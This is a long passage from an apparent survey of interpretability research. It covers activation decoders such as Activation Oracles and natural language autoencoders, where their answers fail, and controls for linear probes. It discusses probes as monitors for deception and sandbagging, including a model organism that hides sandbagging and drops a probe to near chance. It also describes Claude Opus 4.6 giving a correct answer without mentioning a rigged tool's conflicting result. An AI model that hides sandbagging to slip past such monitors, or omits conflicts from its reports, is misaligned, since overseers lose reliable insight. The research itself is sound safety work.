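- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the 1 to 20 tokens before or after them. Any text can supply such examples.

Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Although no training activations came from fine-tuned models, the oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, such as a secret word. They matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks.

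Trained decoders do much better than untrained ones, even on simple questions about a text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave several decoders the last activation of texts of up to 64 tokens and asked about each text's gist and one detail. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained decoders Patchscopes and SelfIE scored 0.03 and 0.12 out of 1, while the trained decoders Activation Oracles and LatentQA scored 0.42 and 0.48.

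### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and Activation Oracles are trained mainly on questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a decoder by checking whether the activation can be rebuilt from the decoder's description.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models made from copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a description z. The *reconstructor* turns z back into an activation, R(z), without seeing h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

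L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here E means the average over activations and descriptions. The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If the squared distance from h̄ averages 0.5 and the squared reconstruction error averages 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

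Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the text's last activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those with a small reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from these descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style.

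The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. But the loss does not reward claims for being true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

The team tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. A description can still score well overall while containing false details.

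The main advantage of an NLA is that nobody has to think of the right question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where it switched to Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and before the user mentioned vodka. The team therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

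NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. But an NLA can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* and saw a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only in the largest.

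| Method | Preparation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Ranked list of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Average over about 1,000 prompts | Ranked list of tokens |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | None if the decoder is a copy of the target | Free text |
| LatentQA, Activation Oracles | Training on questions with known answers | Answer to a question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two models together | Description without a question |

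### Confabulated and vague answers

A *confabulation* is a specific but false claim that a decoder makes about the input or the activation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found many confabulations when they ran the public Activation Oracle for Qwen3-32B on that model's reasoning. In one problem, the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. The oracle answered that the model was uncertain about the number of fish in a pond and was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

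Other answers were partly right. While the model was counting ways to arrange plates, some of them identical, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". Both problems involve arranging repeated items, so the oracle got the type of problem right but made up the details.

Vague answers are harder to catch. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematics problem, so it is rarely false and reveals little. In a test with 33 reasoning transcripts, a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic.

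Multiple-choice questions prevent vague answers. Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle four possible reasons why the model was changing its approach, and the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the same few tokens of text was right 47% of the time. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

NLAs also make false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think confabulations are harder to recognise when the decoder answers a question, because it can build a plausible story around the question.

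### Answers from reconstructed text

An activation contains much of the text that came before it, and context prediction trains Activation Oracles to recover that text. A decoder can therefore reconstruct the nearby text and answer from it, which researchers call *text inversion*. The answer may be correct, but someone who already has the text learns nothing new about the model from it.

Li and colleagues showed that some benchmarks cannot detect this. They trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then gave that text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it questions such as which currency a country uses. This copy received no activations but did at least as well as the LatentQA decoder on four of six kinds of question, and only somewhat worse on the other two.

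A better test keeps the text near the activation the same and changes what came before it. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They copied neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from the model's reasoning about the complete problem into its reasoning about the incomplete one. They then gave the oracle activations from these phrases and asked whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it relied mainly on the words in the phrases.

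In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations just before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

The evidence on sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, is less clear. The oracle's AUROC for recognising sycophantic answers was 0.60 at best. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but this is probably too high because the team tested the probe on its training examples.

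Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute such near-chance results largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". In their version of the task, the original oracle answered correctly 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This tendency may not fully explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC, though from only 20 prompts.

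One experiment did show the oracle detecting something that was not in the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to the model's activations, which barely changed its writing. The oracle's output mentioned the sea and a mischievous mood, while a language model given only the text did not detect the change. However, an added direction may be much easier to detect than the model's ordinary reasoning.

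### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may give a correct answer that the target model does not represent. To test for this, Li and colleagues invented people and trained a target model on their biographies, which the decoder never saw. They then asked the decoder for these people's countries, favourite foods and other attributes, using the target model's activations.

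When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. In a third version, in which the attributes were also made up, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored 0% on every attribute.

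The team also tried the reverse, giving the decoder knowledge that the target model lacked. LatentQA still named the invented attributes 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these correct answers may have been guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

These failures may not come entirely from the decoder. On a larger version of the dataset, a linear probe trained on the target model's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time for people held out from its training, so the activations may not contain the attributes in an easily readable form. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their more broadly trained oracles did recover biographical facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning and that were not in the input.

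Running the decoder without activations directly exposes its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle made from Qwen3 whether Qwen3 was hiding information about topics censored in China. With activations, the oracle detected censorship in one of three answers about Falun Gong and two of three about Tiananmen. Without them, it detected censorship in two of three and all three, respectively. The censored facts were already in the oracle's weights, and its training had apparently made it more likely to reveal them.

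Evidence from NLAs is more encouraging. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had an NLA describe the result. At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

Descriptions that mentioned neither added word named the fourth word even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases. This suggests that the NLA's verbalizer responds to the combined activation rather than recognising the added words and completing the analogy from its own knowledge.

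### Attempts to repair the decoders

Bauer and colleagues concluded that the LatentQA questions encouraged guessing because an activation often does not contain the answer. They had a language model split the target model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text.

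Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Three smaller changes raised it to 0.44: using activations from five neighbouring layers, training on the target model's own reasoning instead of web text, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation.

The improved oracle was less vague and confabulated less, with its score for avoiding confabulation rising from 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal and report frequent confabulations. The oracles they trained for specific tasks often matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe is therefore the simpler choice for a known concept with enough labels.

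Two other measures need no further training. The first is to supply activations from more tokens. When the original oracle explained why a model was about to change its approach, its average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with 50. The score with 50 activations was higher than the target model's score when it was asked the same question with the full text.

The second is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. In a test where the oracle had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten samples had to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but the oracle gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

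Zhao and colleagues make text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the text from the activation, and another answers questions using only this reconstruction. A user can then read the reconstruction to see where an error arose. Their method scored 0.61 on gist and detail questions, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA.

This result has two weaknesses. The same model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers and supplied the rewards during training, so the decoder may have partly learned to satisfy that judge. Also, 28% of the reconstructions were mostly repeated phrases. More fundamentally, the method measures how much of the input an activation retains, while users often want to know what the model inferred from that input.

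### Checking a decoder's answer

The first check is to compare the decoder's claims with the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the Opus 4.6 NLA. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims about the input from each description and judge whether they were true. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Names, numbers and quotations therefore need checking against the input. The study did not test claims about what the model plans or believes, which may be less reliable.

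Claims that recur at several tokens deserve more trust. The team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the last token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens.

They used this pattern to interpret a case in which a tool returned a deliberately wrong result, 492, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

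Recurrence is not enough to show that a claim is true, because decoders also repeat some claims regardless of the activation. The Activation Oracle that kept answering "10" would pass a recurrence test. Running the decoder on unrelated inputs shows which claims it repeats in this way.

Users of decoders that answer questions should also try rewording the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores shift by up to 10% between simple rewordings, such as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, so a "yes" to it is weaker evidence than the same explanation given in answer to the first.

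With an NLA, you can also test a single claim by deleting it from the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Suppose the squared error is 0.15 with the full description. If it rises to 0.19 without "the text is about Korean history" but stays at 0.15 without "the text names King Jungjong", the reconstructor relied on the first claim but not the second.

On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and false claims related to the topic also helped reconstruction, so this check can lower confidence in a claim but cannot confirm it.

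Editing a claim can test whether it affects the model's behaviour. The team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

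Finally, the user should give the same question to a model that sees only the text. Li and colleagues did this for the benchmark with questions about currencies and similar facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone, compared with 64% for the LatentQA decoder and 38% for Patchscopes. Ministral-8B answered 68% correctly from the text alone, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes. On this benchmark, decoding the activations was no more accurate than answering from the text.

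A decoder may be right even when another model can answer well from the text alone. A model that rereads the whole conversation may draw a conclusion that the target model had not reached when it wrote its reply. To test whether the target model had reached it, the user needs cases where the text near the activation is the same but the earlier context differs. A decoder that reads this difference from the activations should change its answer. The Activation Oracle mostly failed to do so when a problem lacked a necessary fact.

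## Controls that rule out simpler explanations of a good score

If a probe scores well on held-out examples, something in the activations predicts the labels. That may be the concept, but the probe may instead have learned the task by itself, used information that even an untrained network passes along, or relied on words that give away the label. Even if the activations do represent the concept, the model may not use it. Four controls test these possibilities. All four use the probe's original context, so it makes sense to run them before testing the probe in a new one.

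| Control | Possibility it tests | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe learned the task by itself | The probe does almost as well on random labels as on real ones |
| Untrained network | The input and the architecture are enough | A network with random weights gives a similar score |
| Text-only baseline and edited texts | The wording gives the answer away | A classifier without activations matches the probe, or the score collapses without the telling passages |
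| Ablation and steering | The model does not use what the probe reads | Changing the probe's direction affects behaviour no more than changing a random direction |

### Random labels

With enough training examples, a flexible probe can learn a task that the network never solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then made a *control task* by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and using it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

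*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, and it could memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

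The usual remedy for low selectivity is a simpler probe. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Larger penalties on the weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not work reliably.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the tag without using the rest of the sentence.

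Later work questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a control accuracy of 74.48% for a probing method that looked highly selective in other tests. Activations contain the word's identity, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

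*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. Memorising many labels takes many bits, so a probe that memorises scores worse on this measure even when its accuracy is high. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard baseline. They treat low selectivity as inconclusive because the tester cannot tell whether the probe relied on the concept or on something else.

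Random labels are a useful control only if they follow a pattern that carries over from the training examples to the test examples, as the fixed tag for each word does. If every example gets its own random label, even the most flexible probe will score at chance on new examples. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict which final answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 will give to a multiple-choice question. A probe with its own attention mechanism was right 87.98% of the time, and a linear probe 31.85%. The attention probe stayed at chance when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe reads the answer instead of working it out. But unless those labels followed a pattern, a probe that worked out the answer would also have stayed at chance.

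*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more informative control. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

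### The same probe on an untrained network

A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through random recurrent layers. A linear probe trained on the output tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, training seemed to add almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for ELMo, so the probe on the random layers probably relied more on recognising individual words.

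*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The tester trains a probe on the real network and then repeats the procedure on B copies with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

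If 3 of 100 random copies score at least as high as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01, the smallest value possible with 100 copies.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a transformer from 2018. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The sentiment probes use the average activation over all the words, which probably reflects which words a review contains even when the weights are random. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

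If a probe fails this test, its score is not evidence that training taught the network the concept. The layer may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, is already available in the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

The tester can also randomise only part of the network. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the token vectors and the output layer in both the real and the random network, but freezes the transformer layers between them. If the real network scores higher, the difference must come from what those layers learned in pre-training.

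### Baselines that see only the text

Text-only baselines show how much the activations add to the information in the wording. The easiest to run is a classifier based on word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, fits a logistic regression to each prompt's word counts, giving more weight to words that few prompts contain (TF-IDF). It uses the same training and test split for the baseline and the probe.

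One variant of the recipe adds pairs of adjacent words, another uses sequences of three to five characters, and a third uses only the length of the prompt. The best of the original recipe and its three variants becomes the baseline, which prevents a builder from choosing a weak one. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

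*Before the Choice* (2026) shows why a probe should be compared with a baseline as well as with chance. The paper tested whether probes could read information about the option that a model had not chosen. The probe had an accuracy of 0.020, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice had an accuracy of 0.195. A probe accuracy of 0.15 might have looked impressive next to chance, but it would still have been worse than the baseline.

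The baseline should be given all the text that the model had processed when the probe read its activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains probes to predict a model's decision about whether to intervene, and compares them with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the input. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterward, and the paper concludes that the decision information developed during the reasoning. But a model often writes down its decision as it reasons, so a classifier that was also given the reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

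Word counts miss anything that depends on meaning, so a probe that will serve as a monitor needs to be compared with a stronger baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses two kinds of language model baseline. It fine-tunes some models as classifiers. It gives others a prompt and two possible continuations, one calling the situation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and takes the more probable continuation as the answer. Comparing probabilities this way avoids refusals, which are common with such material.

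*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results from comparing probes with monitors that read only text. In several studies, probes did as well or better, for example at detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. In another, access to activations did not help an AI agent that audits other models. A probe that only matches a text-reading model may still be worth using because it takes less compute, but its score isn't evidence that the activations contain anything the text doesn't.

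### Removing or editing the telling text

A probe can beat a text-only baseline and still depend on passages that reveal the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. Datasets for these behaviours often contain such passages, for instance in a system prompt that asks for the behaviour or in the model's written reasoning. Filtering them out lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

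The study also trained model organisms that show a behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, barely above chance. Part of this drop may come from the training itself, which may change the model's activations in other ways. Even so, a monitor would be most useful on a model that hides its sandbagging, and the score of 0.89 would have greatly overstated how well the probe works there. The weakness resembles text inversion in verbal decoders, where a correct answer comes from the nearby text.

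To check whether a probe's score depends on passages that reveal the concept, a tester can delete those passages and run the model again on the remaining text. Ignoring the activations at those passages' tokens is not enough, because attention carries their content to later tokens.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes now almost always ranked benign requests above malicious ones, so they were still responding to something in the text. The paper therefore also tests pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in intent. An example would be "Help the admin lock out the attacker" and "Help the attacker lock out the admin".

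Deleting words changes many properties of a text at once. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) edits only one *nuisance*, a property that tends to accompany the concept but is distinct from it. Suppose a probe should detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad. A probe whose score is T + 0.5N scores every review with good service at least 1 and every other review at most 0.5, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet changing only the food from bad to good raises its score by 0.5.

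Klein trained probes on reviews in which service and food agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. On activations from Qwen2.5-7B, the edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. All of these probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC. In a second test, changing the gender in biographies moved a surgeon-or-nurse score by 9% to 42% of the gap. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had a typical effect of only 1% to 6%, so the probes were not reacting to just any edit.

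When service and food were uncorrelated in the training data, the food edits had a much smaller effect. The tests cover only the nuisances that Klein thought of. Two language models also had to approve each edit, and they accepted only 41% of the food edits, so the accepted ones may be unrepresentative.

### Removing a concept from the activations

The remaining control tests whether the model uses the information. *Ablation* removes a direction from the activations and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. For a probe with weights w, the ablated activation is

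h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w·h is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2. The formula subtracts (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now 0. The same is true for every ablated activation, so this probe can no longer distinguish them.

After one probe's directions are removed, a new probe might still find the concept along another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced *amnesic probing*, which repeats the removal. It trains a linear probe, removes its directions, trains another on what remains, and continues until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the changed activations.

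Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted each word correctly. BERT could see the words, so its normal accuracy was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Removed property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
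|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could read where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much harm removing the property did.

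In this table, removing fine parts of speech lowered accuracy by 82 points, but removing 585 random directions caused nearly half that loss, since 585 is most of BERT's 768 dimensions. A further control gives the removed labels back to the model and retrains the last step. Accuracy then recovered completely for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for the grammatical relations between words, so that ablation had also removed something else.

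### What the probe reads and what drives the output

A probe's direction may affect a model's behaviour even though much of what the probe reads does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to judge factual statements deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer for 18.1% of the statements, so the direction does have a causal effect, despite the paper's title.

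The team then used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of the direction were responsible. They ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how strongly a tiny change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same. They removed several sets of 16 features:

| Removed features | Answers that changed |
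|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| Random | 0.7% |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but it changed fewer answers. Some of the features closest to the probe's direction may hardly be active on the statements. The team also selected features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active they are as well as on their direction. Removing 16 of these features changed 17.6% of answers. Looking only at a probe's weights is therefore a poor way to find out what the model uses.

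After the ablations, the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so they had not simply broken it, but they did not make it honest either. In one run, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one model, layer and task.

Probe accuracy also doesn't reliably show where a model uses information. In Chameleon-7B, which processes images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction that a probe could read throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening along it had by far the most effect at layer 5.

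### When an intervention fails

Steering also tests whether a model uses a direction, but by adding the direction instead of removing it. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tried this with the finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a difference-in-means direction separated open from settled outcomes, including on new prompts written by another model. They then added this direction while Gemma chose how much to wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

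If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering the model forwards along it and steering backwards should have opposite effects on the wagers. At the same strength, the average wager rose both times, by 7 francs one way and 12 the other, and the median change was zero.

Walsh and Barkett also ran a positive control, a test in which steering ought to work if the method works at all. They asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled. Strong steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12.0%. Because the direction had little effect even on direct answers about the concept, it is unclear whether steering failed with wagers because Gemma ignores the concept when it wagers or because the direction is a poor way to change the concept. The control was also flawed because some prompts contained the instruction twice.

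A failed intervention can have several other causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that other pathways in the network may compensate for the one the tester changed. Later layers can also recover the removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The linear removal method may have left information in a form that later layers could still use.

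An intervention may also fail because it uses the wrong direction or position. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark's logistic-regression direction had little effect on the model's answers, while the difference in means had a large effect. In two of the models that Ma and Rui studied, changing a planned rhyme worked at the last word of the first line but not at the line break. A failed intervention shows only that this change, at this place and strength, did not affect this behaviour. The negative result is stronger evidence if the same intervention passes a positive control and if several directions and layers all fail.

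Successful interventions also need controls. Removing one concept can remove overlapping ones, and strong steering can damage the output. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, 106 of 216 responses to one group of prompts broke the required format at one steering strength. The tester should count responses that break the format separately and compare the intervention's effect with that of random directions of the same size.

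### Monitors and explanations

A probe can be a useful monitor even if what it detects doesn't cause the behavior, just as a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them. It could detect deception from a trace that no later layer uses, as long as the trace appears when, and only when, the model deceives. For such a monitor, a failed steering experiment matters less than a failure to detect new kinds of deception.

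A concept explains a model's behaviour only if it helps cause that behaviour. For example, "the model refused because it judged the request dangerous" implies that changing this judgement would change at least some refusals. If an intervention reliably changes the judgement but not the refusals, the explanation is probably wrong, however accurately a probe reads the judgement.

A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, describes monitoring systems that use a single direction to detect a behaviour and steer against it, and that also project the direction out of the activations. Detection needs only a reliable correlation between the direction and the behaviour, but steering and projection need the direction to have a causal effect. The post cites Anthropic's observation that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so anyone who relies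 on such an effect has to test it again after further training.

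## Building test cases whose answer is already known

A probe can beat a text-only baseline and still read something other than the intended concept. Known-answer cases can expose this. A good one meets four conditions:

1. The answer comes from a source independent of the probe, such as the model's later output or the way someone trained the model.
2. The text does not give the answer away.
3. Rival explanations of the probe's score predict a different reading.
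4. The model's behaviour shows that it has the information.

Suppose a probe is meant to read a key's location from a model's activations. For "Ann put the key in the red box and then opened the blue box", the correct reading is "red". If the model answers "red" when asked, it has the information. A probe that only tracks the last colour mentioned would read "blue", so this sentence would expose it. "Ann opened the red box and then put the key in the blue box" would not, because "blue" is both the correct answer and the last colour. In multiple-choice questions, randomly changing which letter stands for which option likewise exposes a probe that tracks the letter rather than the option's content.

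Both sentences state where the key is, so a correct reading would not show that the activations provide anything beyond the text, but a wrong reading would still count against the probe. A failure is informative whenever the answer is established independently and the model clearly has the information. For a success to be informative as well, the text and the rival explanations must also point to a different answer.

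### A planned rhyme

When a model writes a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the word that ends its line is the answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this case on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

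The first line doesn't contain "rabbit", but "carrot" and "grab it" make it easy to guess. A decoder that recovered the first line from the activation and predicted the rhyme from that text would also output "rabbit". A better test set would include only couplets where a second model, given just the first line, predicts a different rhyme from the one the target model writes.

To test whether the model used the information, the team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then added Δ, the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions, to the model's activation h at the line break:

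h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of h. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were partly incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that a change at the line break can alter the rhyme. It doesn't fully establish that the model had a plan there, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the added vector may have just made that word more likely. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Haiku is therefore the stronger test case with a known answer.

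### An answer that contradicts a tool

The case in which Opus 4.6 kept its answer of 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 meets more of the conditions. We know from arithmetic that 491 is correct. A decoder that only repeated the nearest number in the text would output 492 after the tool call. The model replied 491, so it had the correct answer by the time it responded.

The reply does not show when the model worked out the answer. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had done so before calling the tool, but it might also have recalculated after seeing a suspicious result. The text also doesn't rule out a guess by the decoder, which might have recovered the problem from the activation and calculated 491 itself.

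Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the timing with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, before the tool call. Both this early result and the tool's 492 contributed to the model's answer, but the early result contributed more.

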